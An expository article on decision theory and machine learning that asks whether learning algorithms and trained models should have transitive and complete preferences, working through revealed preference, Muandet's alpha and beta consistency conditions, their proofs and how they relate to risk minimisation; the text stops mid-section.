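# Whether learning agents should be required to have transitive and complete preferences

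## Preferences, choices and learning: the background

In decision theory and economics, a preference relation describes how an agent compares its options. The relation is complete if it covers every pair of options. It is transitive if an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. If both conditions hold, all the options fit on one ranking, possibly with ties. Economists usually treat such a ranking as the minimum requirement for rational choice. Whether learning machines should meet the same standard is a newer question. It applies both to the algorithms that select a model from data and to the resulting models, such as the language models that people now consult about what to buy or whom to hire.

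Both failures are easy to produce. Take a system that recommends flats, with three flats on offer:

| Flat | Monthly rent (euros) | Floor area (square metres) | Commute (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 60 | 24 |
| B | 940 | 62 | 22 |
| C | 920 | 58 | 20 |

Suppose the system sensibly ignores any difference smaller than 30 euros, 3 square metres or 3 minutes, since no tenant would care. It then picks A over B on rent alone, B over C on floor area alone, and C over A on commute alone. Whichever flat it recommends, it picks another over that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a well-known example with the same structure, about boxes of Christmas ornaments.

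Under a more cautious rule, the system would rank one flat above another only if the first is at least as good on price, size and commute. A is cheaper than B but smaller. B is larger than C but more expensive. C has a shorter commute than A but less space. This rule removes the cycle, but the system can no longer rank any two of the flats, so it can't recommend one.

Neither rule is silly, and groups of people run into the same trouble. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, point out that the two most standard ways of combining the views of a board of directors or a family each break one of the conditions. Ranking one option above another only when nobody objects gives an incomplete relation, and majority voting can give a cyclic one. (If the three columns of the table vote on the flats, the majority goes round in a circle too, in the opposite direction.)

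### Weak preference and what follows from it

It is simplest to start from one relation and define the others from it. An agent *weakly prefers* f to g if it ranks f at least as high as g. For any two options there are then three kinds of case:

- The agent *strictly prefers* f to g if it weakly prefers f to g but not g to f.
- It is *indifferent* between them if it weakly prefers each to the other.
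- They are *incomparable* for it if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, so no two options are incomparable. Transitivity requires that if the agent weakly prefers f to g, and g to h, then it weakly prefers f to h. Neither condition implies the other. The flat-finder that ignores small differences has complete but intransitive preferences, and the cautious one has transitive but incomplete preferences.

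Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because an agent in either state may accept whichever option it is given. Slightly improving one option distinguishes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If she were indifferent and her preferences were transitive, sparing one minor pyramid would lead her to give up the others and keep the panda. Most people in her position would still be unable to say which they preferred, which suggests that they did not consider the two losses equally bad.

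Transitivity of weak preference rules out more than strict cycles, because it requires indifference to be transitive as well. The standard counterexample is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next, yet strictly prefer the first cup to the last. These preferences violate transitivity without containing a cycle of strict preferences. A weaker condition, *acyclicity*, forbids only strict cycles. Someone who finds cycles absurd is therefore not committed to full transitivity, but people arguing for the standard sometimes move from one to the other without justifying the step.

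### Reading preferences off choices

An observer cannot see a person's preferences. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even modern analysis of demand still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and proposed to build the theory of the consumer without referring to the consumer's mental states. Economists now call his approach *revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals a preference for the basket bought.

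For example, on Monday a loaf of bread costs 1 and a bottle of milk costs 2. A shopper buys four loaves and one bottle for 6, and could have had two loaves and two bottles for the same price. On Tuesday milk goes up to 3, and the shopper buys two loaves and two bottles for 8, although Monday's basket would have cost only 7. The shopper has chosen each basket when the other was affordable, so each is revealed preferred to the other, which Samuelson's *weak axiom* forbids. In 1948 Samuelson wrote that the "individual guinea-pig" in the market "reveals his preference pattern-if there is such a consistent pattern", and whether there is one has to be tested. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) recount in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom in 1950 from pairs of baskets to chains of any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out when a finite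 list of purchases is consistent with a shopper who maximises some utility function, meaning a numerical score for each basket.

Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, credit Kenneth Arrow (1959) and Marcel Richter (1966) with extending the idea beyond shopping to abstract settings, where the options can be anything and a menu can be any set of options. Amartya Sen's 1971 work belongs to the same line of research. The central object in this general theory is a *choice correspondence*, a rule that assigns to each menu a non-empty subset of it, containing the options chosen. The subset can contain several options if the agent would accept any of them. An option f is revealed to be weakly preferred to g if f is among the options chosen when only f and g are on the menu. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) describe the traditional view, on which choice is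 rational if there is a preference relation whose top elements on every menu are the chosen options.

That view leaves open which conditions the preference relation must satisfy. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) notes that acyclicity is enough for a relation to yield a choice from every finite menu, and that completeness and transitivity are further, stronger requirements. There is also no single agreed doctrine to appeal to. Hands (2014) argues in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* that revealed preference is a broad programme containing several sharply different theories.

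The revealed relation is complete by construction, because a choice correspondence always selects at least one option from any pair. This matters for machines because an agent that cannot compare f with g still has to choose, and its choice looks like a preference. Nishimura and Ok respond by giving the agent two relations, a transitive but possibly incomplete one for the comparisons it finds easy and a complete but possibly intransitive one for the choices it makes when pressed. If they are right, some of the intransitivity that observers find in forced choices is really incompleteness.

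The other feature is how much the observer sees. In Richter's framework the observer knows every option the agent would accept from each menu, whereas in Afriat's the observer typically sees one pick per menu and cannot tell a tie from a strict preference. A mathematician who writes down a learning algorithm has the information Richter assumes, while someone who questions a language model usually has only what Afriat assumes.

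### How a learning algorithm chooses

In machine learning, a model is a rule that turns an input into a prediction. Training starts with a set of candidate models, called the *hypothesis class*, and each candidate is a *hypothesis*. The class might contain every straight line through a scatter of points, or every setting of the billions of adjustable numbers in a neural network. The learning algorithm uses data to select from the class.

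To select, it needs a measure of error. A *loss function* assigns a number to each prediction according to how far it misses the truth, and a common choice is the square of the error. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a patient will stay from a severity score. Three past patients had scores of 1, 2 and 3, and stayed 2, 3 and 5 days. The class contains three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Predicted days | Squared errors | Average loss |
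|---|---|---|---|
| f: the score plus one | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| g: twice the score | 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 1 | 2/3 |
| h: always three days | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 0, 4 | 5/3 |

The average in the last column is the *empirical risk*. For a sample of m cases with inputs x₁, …, xₘ and true outcomes y₁, …, yₘ, and a loss function ℓ, the empirical risk of a hypothesis h is

r̂(h) = (1/m) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₘ), yₘ)].

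*Empirical risk minimisation* selects the hypotheses in the class with the lowest r̂. In the example it selects f, and it would select g if the hospital removed f from the class.

The hospital needs a hypothesis that works for the next patient, not just the last three. The *risk* of a hypothesis is its expected loss, r(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], averaged over all the cases that the same source of data could produce. Nobody can compute this directly, so the algorithm estimates it from the sample. The estimate can be misleading, because a hypothesis that memorised the three patients would have an empirical risk of zero and might be useless on the fourth. Designers guard against this by keeping the class of hypotheses small or by penalising complexity. With large neural networks, training only lowers the objective gradually, with no guarantee of reaching the minimum.

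In the language of choice theory, the hypothesis class is the menu and the learning algorithm is the choice correspondence. Samuelson asked whether a shopper's choices from different menus fit a single ranking, and we can ask the same about an algorithm's choices from different hypothesis classes.

### Two kinds of chooser

The term *learning agent* covers both a learning algorithm, which chooses among models, and the trained system that results, which chooses among actions or answers, such as which flat to recommend or which reply to give. Conclusions about one kind of choice often do not hold for the other, even though the same mathematics describes both.

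The best-known argument for transitivity is the *money pump*. A trader offers an agent with cyclic preferences a series of swaps, each for a small fee, until the agent has what it started with and less money. A trained system that shops on somebody's behalf could meet such a trader. An algorithm that selects one model for a hospital and then stops makes no trades, so the argument would need substantial changes to apply to it. Conversely, an engineer may want an algorithm's selections to stay stable when the hypothesis class grows or shrinks, because comparing classes is a routine part of building models. This practical reason does not give a language model grounds to rank every pair of holiday destinations.

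A consistent algorithm can also produce an inconsistent model. Empirical risk minimisation can rank all the candidate language models by how well each predicts a body of text, and this ranking is complete and transitive. But the text comes from millions of people who disagree with one another, so even the top-ranked model may give answers that favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

Philosophers also disagree about whether machines have preferences at all. Some hold that preferences are states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view implies that machines have none, though their behaviour may still look like choice guided by a preference relation. Functionalists attribute preferences to anything whose behaviour is best explained that way, including machines. Much of what follows does not depend on settling this dispute, because transitivity and completeness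 are conditions on a pattern of choices, and an algorithm or a language model can satisfy or break them whatever goes on inside it. But the dispute does have to be settled before anyone can say that a machine with cyclic choices is irrational and not merely badly built.

### What "required" can mean

People who say that a rational agent must have transitive and complete preferences may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different defence.

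One claim is that transitivity is part of what "preference" means. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, he argued, it would be unclear what measuring length amounted to, and we should likewise interpret "preferred to" as transitive. On this reading, if a system's choices run in a circle, either it has no preferences over those options or the observer has described the options wrongly, and the circle does not show that the agent is defective. No experiment could refute this claim, which is a weakness if we want to learn about machines from it. The analogy also gives little support for completeness, since a relation that leaves some pairs unranked is still recognisably a comparison.

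A second claim is that real agents fall short of an ideal and should come closer to it where they can. Psychologists have documented intransitive human choices since Amos Tversky's experiments of 1969, but this does not trouble defenders of the ideal, who never said that people live up to it. They still need to explain why coming closer is better and what an agent may have to give up to do so. Rational choice theory has a strong tradition of treating full transitivity as a prerequisite of rationality, but the tradition alone does not explain this. Muandet (2022) recently defended the ideal for learning algorithms, arguing that consistency of choice is a property any learning algorithm should have.

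The third claim, a more modest one from engineering, is that a violation is a warning sign. If a system picks A over B, B over C and C over A, something has probably gone wrong and somebody should investigate. This claim requires no theory of rationality, only evidence that violations tend to accompany faults that matter and that harmless violations are rare enough to make investigating worthwhile. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, advocates the standard for language models largely on these grounds, as a check on their answers and a penalty in their training, while insisting that a perfectly coherent model may still have terrible aims.

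## The consistency conditions and the ranking they imply

Textbooks usually define a learner as a rule that turns data into a model. In *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019), for instance, a learner maps samples of any size to single hypotheses in a fixed class. Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, instead holds the data fixed and varies the class. A learning algorithm is then a map L that assigns to each hypothesis class F in some collection a non-empty subset L(F) of F. This makes L a choice correspondence with hypotheses as the options. The change is smaller than it sounds, because a learning method in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also takes the class as an input, along with the sample.

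Muandet's L returns a set because hypotheses can tie, and a set can include all the tied hypotheses. Suppose the data consist of two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the candidates are polynomials. The curves x, x² and x³ all pass through both points, so each has an empirical risk of zero. As *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) points out, "empirical risk minimisation" therefore does not name a single procedure, since rules that break ties differently all qualify.

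In practice, engineers create different classes when they choose a model's settings, such as the number of layers in a neural network. All the networks with the same settings form one class, and the algorithm selects a network from it by tuning the remaining parameters. Muandet also assumes that the algorithm can run on any class of one, two or three hypotheses, because these are the simplest cases in which we would expect it to work.

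### Conditions for shrinking and growing classes

P₁ is the class of straight lines, P₂ is the class of polynomials of degree at most two, and P₃ is the class of polynomials of degree at most three. Each class contains the one before it. A line, for example, is a quadratic whose squared term has a coefficient of zero.

Property alpha covers what happens when a class shrinks:

If G ⊆ F, h ∈ G and h ∈ L(F), then h ∈ L(G).

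An algorithm that selects the line x from P₃ must also select it from P₂ and P₁, because the condition requires a selected option to remain selected when other options are removed. Border's *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (2012) traces the condition to John Nash's theory of bargaining and to Herman Chernoff, who proposed it as a test of rationality for statistical decision procedures. Applying it to learning algorithms is therefore close to Chernoff's original use.

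Property beta covers what happens when a class grows. In Amartya Sen's version:

If G ⊆ F, f and g are both in L(G), and g ∈ L(F), then f ∈ L(F).

On the two data points, empirical risk minimisation selects both x and x² from P₂, along with every other curve in P₂ that passes through the points. Beta therefore requires that if it selects x from P₃, it also selects x². It meets this requirement because any algorithm that ranks hypotheses by their risk satisfies both conditions. An engineer could break beta by adding a preference for simple curves only when the class includes cubics. Then x and x² would tie in P₂, but only x would be selected from P₃. Adding the same preference to every class would not break beta, because x would then be preferred to x² in every class that contains both.

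Muandet's printed formula for beta is slightly stronger than Sen's. It requires that L(G) ⊆ L(F) whenever G ⊆ F, h ∈ G and h ∈ L(F), even if the algorithm does not select h from G. In one of Border's examples, an agent chooses x from {x, y, z} but y from {x, y}. This satisfies Sen's beta, because the agent chooses only one option from the smaller menu. It violates Muandet's formula, because the agent chooses y from the smaller menu but not from the larger one. The two formulas are equivalent when alpha holds, since alpha guarantees that the algorithm selects h from G. Muandet assumes both alpha and beta, so the theorem is unaffected, and the paper's verbal explanation of beta matches Sen's version. Anyone who wants to test beta separately should use Sen's formula.

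### The proof

L weakly prefers f to g, written f ≽ g, if f ∈ L({f, g}). Muandet proves that if L satisfies alpha and beta, this relation is complete and transitive and determines what L selects from every class.

The ranking ≽ is complete because L({f, g}) is not empty. It contains f or g or both, so f ≽ g or g ≽ f.

For transitivity, suppose f ≽ g and g ≽ h, and run the algorithm on {f, g, h}. It has to return something.

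1. If it selects h, then by alpha it also selects h from {g, h}. It selects g from that pair too, because g ≽ h. By beta it must then select g from {f, g, h}.
2. If it selects g from {f, g, h}, then by alpha it also selects g from {f, g}. It selects f from that pair too, because f ≽ g. By beta it must then select f from {f, g, h}.
3. So f is among the hypotheses it selects from {f, g, h}, whatever else it selects. By alpha it also selects f from {f, h}, which means that f ≽ h.

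We still have to show that L(F) consists of exactly those members of F that L weakly prefers to every member of F. If L selects f from F, then by alpha it selects f from every pair {f, g} with g in F. Conversely, suppose f ≽ g for every g in F. L(F) is not empty, so it contains some g. If g is f, we are done. Otherwise, g is in L({f, g}) by alpha, and f is in it too because f ≽ g, so f is in L(F) by beta.

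Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, points out that n options give 2ⁿ − 1 menus. Ten hypotheses therefore form 1,023 classes but only 45 pairs. By the second result, a consistent algorithm's choices from those 45 pairs determine its choices from all the other classes.

### What each assumption contributes

Four small examples show what goes wrong without each assumption. The middle columns give what the algorithm selects from each class.

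| Case | {f, g} | {g, h} | {f, h} | {f, g, h} | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | f | g | h | f | alpha |
| Cycle with abstention | f | g | h | nothing | non-empty output |
| Intransitive ties | f | g, h | f, h | f, h | beta |
| Reversal | f | g | f | g | alpha |

The flat-finder that ignored small differences is an example of a cycle. Alpha requires that the flat it recommends out of three also be its choice from every pair containing that flat, but in one of those pairs it picks the other flat. Alpha alone therefore excludes strict cycles, as long as the algorithm has to choose when all the options in the cycle are available. An algorithm that returns no recommendation in that case satisfies alpha and beta even though its pairwise choices form a cycle. Dean gives a variant in which nobody has observed a choice from the full set of three, so both conditions hold trivially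 although no transitive ranking fits the three pairwise choices. The theorem therefore needs choices from triples as well as pairs.

In Schenone's (2024) *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, a holiday-maker chooses Amsterdam over Brussels but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of those cities. There is no strict cycle and alpha holds, but weak preference is intransitive because Brussels ties with Korea and Korea ties with Amsterdam, while Brussels loses to Amsterdam. Only beta excludes this. Muandet illustrates inconsistent behaviour with a reversal, in which the algorithm's pairwise choices fit the ranking f, g, h, but it selects g when all three are available.

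Most software returns a single model, in which case beta imposes no constraint, and Dean notes that alpha is enough for a strict ranking. Whether the algorithm satisfies alpha then depends on how it breaks ties. If it picks at random among equally good curves, it might return x from P₃ and x² from P₂, and so violate alpha without favouring either curve. Dean makes the same point with a buyer who doesn't care whether a screwdriver's handle is red or blue. The buyer will sometimes take one and sometimes the other, and it seems harsh to call that irrational. An algorithm can avoid the problem by breaking ties in a fixed order.

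### Completeness comes from forced output

The proof of completeness uses only the fact that the algorithm returns something from every pair, not alpha or beta. Schenone derives completeness in the same way. Completeness is therefore a weak finding about any particular agent. Border imagines having no feeling that relates a holiday in Cork to one in Ayr, yet a traveller who has to go somewhere will go to one or the other. An algorithm choosing from {f, g} can return f, g or both, and revealed preference records these as a strict preference for f, a strict preference for g, and indifference. No output represents incomparability, so revealed preference in this sense can never show it.

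Gaps in an agent's preferences still show up in its choices. Suzumura (2006), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, distinguishes two ways of choosing by a preference relation. An agent can choose the *greatest* options, those it weakly prefers to everything on the menu, or the *maximal* options, those to which it strictly prefers nothing on the menu. The agent must be indifferent between any two greatest options, but two maximal options may be incomparable. If the relation is complete, both methods select the same options.

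The cautious flat-finder, which could not compare A with B, shows what follows for beta. Add a flat D that matches B in size and commute but costs 930 euros instead of 940. The system ranks D above B, but it cannot compare D with A, which is cheaper and smaller. If its owner insists on an answer from every menu, the natural solution is to return the maximal flats:

- from A and B, both
- from A and D, both
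- from B and D, only D
- from A, B and D, A and D.

These ties are again intransitive. The system's choices reveal complete but intransitive preferences, even though its own comparisons are transitive and have gaps. So although the proof needs no separate assumption of completeness, beta rules out the most natural way for a system with gaps to answer every question. The system could satisfy beta by settling each deadlock in favour of the cheaper flat. Its choices would then reveal a full ranking, but part of it would come from the tie-breaking rule. An observer who sees only a system's choices would need further tests to tell whether intransitive ties come from gaps or from differences too small to notice.

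In *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference*, Freer and Martinelli (2021) obtain a related result about when some preference relation could have produced an observed list of choices. The relation may also have to satisfy a further property, such as ranking two baskets the same way after both double in size. If they do not require transitivity, then whenever some relation with the property fits the data, a complete one does too. Their proof fills in the missing comparisons by a procedure they call "rather arbitrary", so the added comparisons give no information about the agent. If they also require transitivity, they need extra assumptions about the property and the data to guarantee a complete relation.

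In a footnote, Freer and Martinelli acknowledge that their framework assumes some comparability. They require a chosen option to be at least as good as everything else on the menu. A weaker rule would require only that no other option be better. They say that under the weaker rule, no theory could have testable content unless it explicitly assumed completeness. Their framework needs no separate assumption of completeness partly because its definition of a chosen option already includes much of it.

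### The weak axiom and its two parts

Economists more often state the standard as the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which generalises Samuelson's rule about baskets of goods. If an agent ever chooses f from a menu that contains g, it must never choose g and reject f from another menu that contains both. (Border counts four ways to read Samuelson's idea once an agent may choose several options at a time, and considers this one the most common.)

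Alpha and beta together imply the weak axiom. Suppose an algorithm selects f from F and g from G, and both classes contain both hypotheses. Alpha implies that it selects both f and g from {f, g}, and beta then implies that it selects f from G, as the weak axiom requires. The converse also holds if the algorithm returns something from every class, so internal consistency and the weak axiom are then equivalent.

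Schenone separates two things that the weak axiom does at once: it makes the revealed preference a proper ranking, and it makes that ranking predict choices from larger menus. Schenone gives each of them its own axiom:

- Axiom τ (tau) concerns pairs only. If the agent chooses f alone from {f, h}, and weakly prefers h to g, then it chooses f alone from {f, g}. This holds exactly when the revealed preference is complete and transitive.
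- Axiom ρ (rho) connects pairs with larger menus. For any other option g on a menu, the agent chooses f from the menu exactly when it chooses f from {f, g} and would still choose f if g were missing. This holds exactly when the agent chooses from every menu the options that no other option beats in a pair.

Neither axiom implies the other. The holiday-maker satisfies ρ but violates τ. Schenone also describes a shopper who satisfies τ but violates ρ. When choosing between two fruits at a time, the shopper ranks apples first, bananas and kiwis tied, and dates last, but when all four are on sale, the shopper picks apples and dates. An engineer who compares models only two at a time can therefore confirm a perfect ranking and still not know which model the algorithm would select from the whole class.

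The separation also allows a weaker standard. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* recounts Sen's result that some relation, transitive or not, accounts for an agent's choices exactly when they satisfy alpha and a condition called *gamma*. Gamma requires that an option the agent chooses from each of two menus also be among its choices when the menus are combined. Under Schenone's assumptions, alpha and gamma together are equivalent to ρ. Someone who wants an algorithm's selections to follow fixed pairwise comparisons, but sees no reason why ties should be transitive, can require only ρ.

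### What the model leaves out

Muandet's definition requires the algorithm to return a member of the class it was given, which learning theorists call *proper* learning. Many useful methods don't do this. A learner that averages the predictions of f and g usually produces a model that is neither f nor g, so when it is given {f, g}, we can't infer a preference between them from its output. An engineer could enlarge the class to include every average of its members, but the learner would then be choosing from a different set of options.

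The definition also excludes algorithms that sometimes return nothing. Muandet writes that relaxing this requirement would add technical complications but leave the paper's main results intact. However, the ranking proof as it stands uses the requirement three times, for pairs, for triples and for the class F. Without it, an algorithm could return nothing from {f, g}, which is the only output that would show the two hypotheses to be incomparable, since neither would then be weakly preferred to the other.

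The largest omission is optimisation. Muandet first counts the starting point and the search method as parts of the algorithm, but later says the analysis ignores them completely. This hardly matters for the polynomials, because a computer can find the best-fitting curve exactly. But a trained neural network depends on where the search was when training stopped, and adding parameters can change where it ends up. Muandet accepts that this may break internal consistency in practice, but denies that it makes the property less desirable.

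The assumption about pairs also seems hard to justify for neural networks. The usual training procedure improves a network through many small adjustments, so it cannot run on a class that contains only two separate networks. An engineer can still compare the two by their scores, but then the choice depends on the scoring rule and not on the training procedure.

How serious this is depends on what the theory is for. Border notes that a theorem requiring choices from every pair and triple is useless for testing whether shoppers are rational, because no shopper ever faces most of those menus. It can still help someone setting criteria for a procedure, as Arrow and Sen did when they studied collective decisions, because they could ask whether the procedure would behave reasonably on menus it might never be given. Muandet uses the theory in this second way.

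### Why Muandet calls the standard necessary

Muandet calls internal consistency a necessary property of any learning algorithm, while acknowledging that people sometimes violate it and citing counterexamples collected by Sen. Muandet gives two reasons for choosing alpha and beta over other conditions in the economic literature. First, they govern what happens when an engineer shrinks or enlarges a hypothesis class, for instance by changing the number of units in a network or the strength of the penalty on complexity. Second, Muandet finds internal consistency hard to argue against as a requirement on algorithms, even if people violate it. Muandet adds that the paper's main theorem, about learning from several sources of data, needs no further rationality conditions.

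On this account, inconsistency does the most harm to *model selection*, the task of deciding which class to use. If alpha holds, the best hypothesis in a large class is also the best in any smaller class that contains it. If alpha fails, the best hypothesis in the large class may not be the best in the smaller one, even on the same data, so an engineer cannot treat success in one class as evidence about any other. Muandet describes model selection without internal consistency as "cumbersome" in one place and "extremely hard" in another.

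## How the standard relates to risk minimisation

Muandet's warning about model selection would matter little if ordinary training methods automatically satisfied internal consistency. In theory, most of them do, because they give each hypothesis a number and select whichever has the lowest. Any such procedure satisfies both alpha and beta.

### Exact minimisers are consistent

Let r be a function that gives every hypothesis one real number, and let

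L(F) = {h ∈ F : r(h) ≤ r(g) for all g ∈ F}.

Muandet proves that L is internally consistent, and the argument is short:

- For alpha, suppose h minimises r over F and also belongs to a smaller class G. Every member of G is a member of F, so none of them has a lower value than h. So h minimises r over G.
- For beta, suppose f and g both minimise r over G. Then r(f) = r(g). If g also minimises r over the larger class F, then f does too, because it has the same value.

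The proof requires only that r(h) does not depend on which other hypotheses are in the class, however the numbers are obtained. Four common methods meet this condition, as the three rules for predicting a hospital stay from a severity score illustrate (f adds one to the score, g doubles it, and h always predicts three days).

| Method | Number it minimises | f | g | h | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
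| Empirical | average squared error | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | f, g, h |
| Regularised | average squared error plus the square of the slope | 1.33 | 4.67 | 1.67 | f, h, g |
| Structural | average squared error, plus 1.5 unless the rule is a constant | 1.83 | 2.17 | 1.67 | h, f, g |
| Worst-case | largest squared error | 1 | 1 | 4 | f and g tied, then h |

*Regularised* risk minimisation adds a penalty for large or steep hypotheses. Its objective is r̂(h) + λΩ(‖h‖), where the norm ‖h‖ measures the size of the hypothesis, Ω is an increasing function, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the table, the norm is the slope, Ω squares it, and λ is 1.

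*Structural* risk minimisation arranges the hypotheses in nested classes, such as constant functions within the class of straight lines, and penalises each hypothesis according to the smallest class that contains it. If k(h) is the position of that class in the hierarchy, the objective is r̂(h) + pen(k(h)). The designer has to fix the hierarchy in advance, because a learner that rebuilt it for every new class could give the same hypothesis different penalties.

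*Worst-case* risk minimisation minimises the highest of several risks, maxᵢ rᵢ(h). Here each patient counts as a separate source of risk. Taking a maximum assumes that the risks share a scale, which is harder to defend when the sources are hospitals in different countries. If a designer measures each risk against the best that the class can achieve, the result depends on the class and the proof no longer applies.

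The four methods rank the same three rules in four different ways, and each is internally consistent. The consistency guarantee covers only one objective at a time. If the hospital raises λ from 1 to 2, the scores of f and h become 2.33 and 1.67, so the regularised method switches from f to h. Alpha and beta don't apply to this switch, because the ranking has changed but the class has not. Muandet describes adjusting the regularisation constant as shrinking or enlarging the class, which fits a hard limit on the norm but not a penalty. An engineer who tunes λ separately for each class has no guarantee of consistency, because the same hypothesis may get a different score in each.

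The proof also assumes that a minimum exists. Suppose a classifier separates its training cases perfectly, and its loss falls as it becomes more confident in the right answers. Doubling its weights makes it more confident and always lowers the loss, so no weights minimise the loss and L(F) is empty. Dean gives a purely mathematical example, which is that there is no largest number strictly between 0 and 1. Penalising the norm of the classifier's weights or capping them solves the problem.

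### From consistency back to a risk function

Conversely, when there are finitely many hypotheses, any internally consistent algorithm behaves exactly as if it were minimising some function. Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* proves this for choices in general by adding one option at a time and giving it a number that fits among those already assigned, though a counting argument is quicker.

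If an algorithm is internally consistent, a complete and transitive ranking ≽ of hypotheses determines every selection it makes. Let r(h) be the number of hypotheses ranked strictly above h.

1. If f ≽ g, then anything strictly preferred to f is also strictly preferred to g, by transitivity. So r(f) ≤ r(g).
2. If f ≽ g is false, then g is strictly preferred to f, by completeness. Everything that beats g also beats f, and so does g itself. So r(f) ≥ r(g) + 1.

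Therefore f ≽ g exactly when r(f) ≤ r(g), and the algorithm selects from each class the members with the lowest r.

This r is only a count and need not be the expected loss of anything, so the theorem does not show that a consistent algorithm selects for accurate prediction. The function r is also not unique. According to Dean, two functions give the same choices exactly when one is a strictly increasing transformation of the other. We can therefore test whether somebody's choices maximise a utility function, but those choices cannot show that one snack has twice the utility of another. Similarly, an algorithm's selections can show that it ranks f above g, but not by how much.

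For example, minimising the average squared error and minimising its square root always select the same hypotheses. Muandet treats this as a kind of protection, since a trivial manipulation of the risk can't affect what the algorithm selects. But it covers only changes to the whole objective. If the hospital takes the square root of the average error before adding the squared slope, the scores of f and h become 1.58 and 1.29, so the method now selects h instead of f. Two engineers who rank models by error in the same way can therefore select different models after adding the same penalty.

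### A consistent rule that no single number can represent

The converse still holds if the hypotheses can be listed in an infinite sequence, but it can fail for larger classes. Most textbook classes are larger because their weights can be any real number.

Take the rule "lowest loss first, then smallest norm". It compares any two hypotheses and never goes round in a circle, so selecting by it is internally consistent. It is also a realistic rule. When many linear models fit the data equally well, gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero with small enough steps, converges to the one with the smallest norm. (Gradient descent is the standard search method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest.)

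Now suppose that no patient in the hospital's sample has diabetes, but the hypotheses include a weight for it. Changing this weight changes the norm of a hypothesis and leaves its loss alone. So for every loss t in some interval, the class contains a hypothesis aₜ with a diabetes weight of zero and a hypothesis bₜ with the same loss and a larger norm. Suppose a function r represented the rule, with lower values for better hypotheses. An argument that Dean gives for preferences in general shows that this is impossible:

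1. The rule prefers aₜ to bₜ, so r(aₜ) < r(bₜ). There is a fraction between any two different numbers, so we can pick a fraction qₜ between these.
2. If s is a lower loss than t, the rule prefers bₛ to aₜ, so r(bₛ) < r(aₜ). The gap for s therefore lies entirely below the gap for t, and qₛ and qₜ are different fractions.
3. Every real number in the interval would then have a fraction of its own. But the fractions can be put in a list and the real numbers in an interval can't, so there are not enough fractions to go round.

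No fixed penalty on the squared norm, however small, reproduces the rule for every pair of hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis has a loss of 0.10 and a squared norm of 5, and another has a loss of 0.11 and a squared norm of 1. The rule selects the first. With λ = 0.01, the penalised totals are 0.15 and 0.12, so the penalty favours the second. Lowering λ to 0.001 corrects this pair, but it gets a pair with the same squared norms and losses of 0.1000 and 0.1001 wrong. Any fixed λ lets a large enough reduction in norm offset a higher loss, which the rule never allows.

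The rule lacks continuity. If two hypotheses have the same loss, it chooses the smaller one, but even a tiny increase in that hypothesis's loss reverses the choice. Dean states a theorem that restores the link for choices that vary continuously with the menu, provided that the options form a compact space (for weights, a closed and bounded set) and that every closed set of them can be a menu. Alpha, beta and continuity together then guarantee a continuous ranking, and a theorem of Gérard Debreu shows that a continuous function can represent any such ranking.

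Muandet notes that an internally consistent algorithm is not always a risk minimiser. The difference matters little in practice, because a computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits and so can represent only finitely many hypotheses. But it shows that requiring a ranking is weaker than requiring a single score.

### How little the standard demands

An algorithm that selects the hypothesis with the *highest* loss is internally consistent, because it minimises −r̂ and the proof applies to it unchanged. Of the hospital's three rules, it would select h, the worst, and if the hospital removed h, it would select g. An algorithm that ignores the data and picks whichever model comes first alphabetically is also internally consistent.

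So a pass is not evidence of accuracy. It is not evidence of generalisation either, because an exact minimiser can select a hypothesis that has only memorised its training cases. Internal consistency is also unrelated to *statistical consistency*, which means that the risk of the selected hypothesis approaches the lowest risk in the class as the sample grows. Empirical risk minimisation over a finite class has this property under standard assumptions, whereas maximising the loss does not.

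In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) makes the more radical criticism that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. The loss maximiser supports at least part of this. Its choices are as orderly as those of a good algorithm, and we can tell that something is wrong only from the designer's purpose. But designers of learning algorithms usually have an external objective, the loss function they wrote down. They can check directly whether an algorithm lowers it, and an algorithm that minimises it exactly will be internally consistent anyway. Testing alpha and beta is more informative when nobody has written the objective down.

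The ranking also depends on the sample. Suppose a fourth patient arrives with a severity score of 4 and stays eight days. The average losses of f, g and h become 2.5, 0.5 and 7.5, so g overtakes f. This breaks neither alpha nor beta, because both conditions compare selections from different classes on the same data. An algorithm could prefer f to g on one sample, g to h on a second and h to f on a third, and still satisfy both conditions on each sample. An engineer who draws fresh test cases for each pair of models can therefore find a cycle even if the algorithm is consistent on each sample.

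### Minimising approximately

Exact minimisation is rare outside simple models. A natural way to relax it is to accept any hypothesis whose risk is close enough to the lowest in the class:

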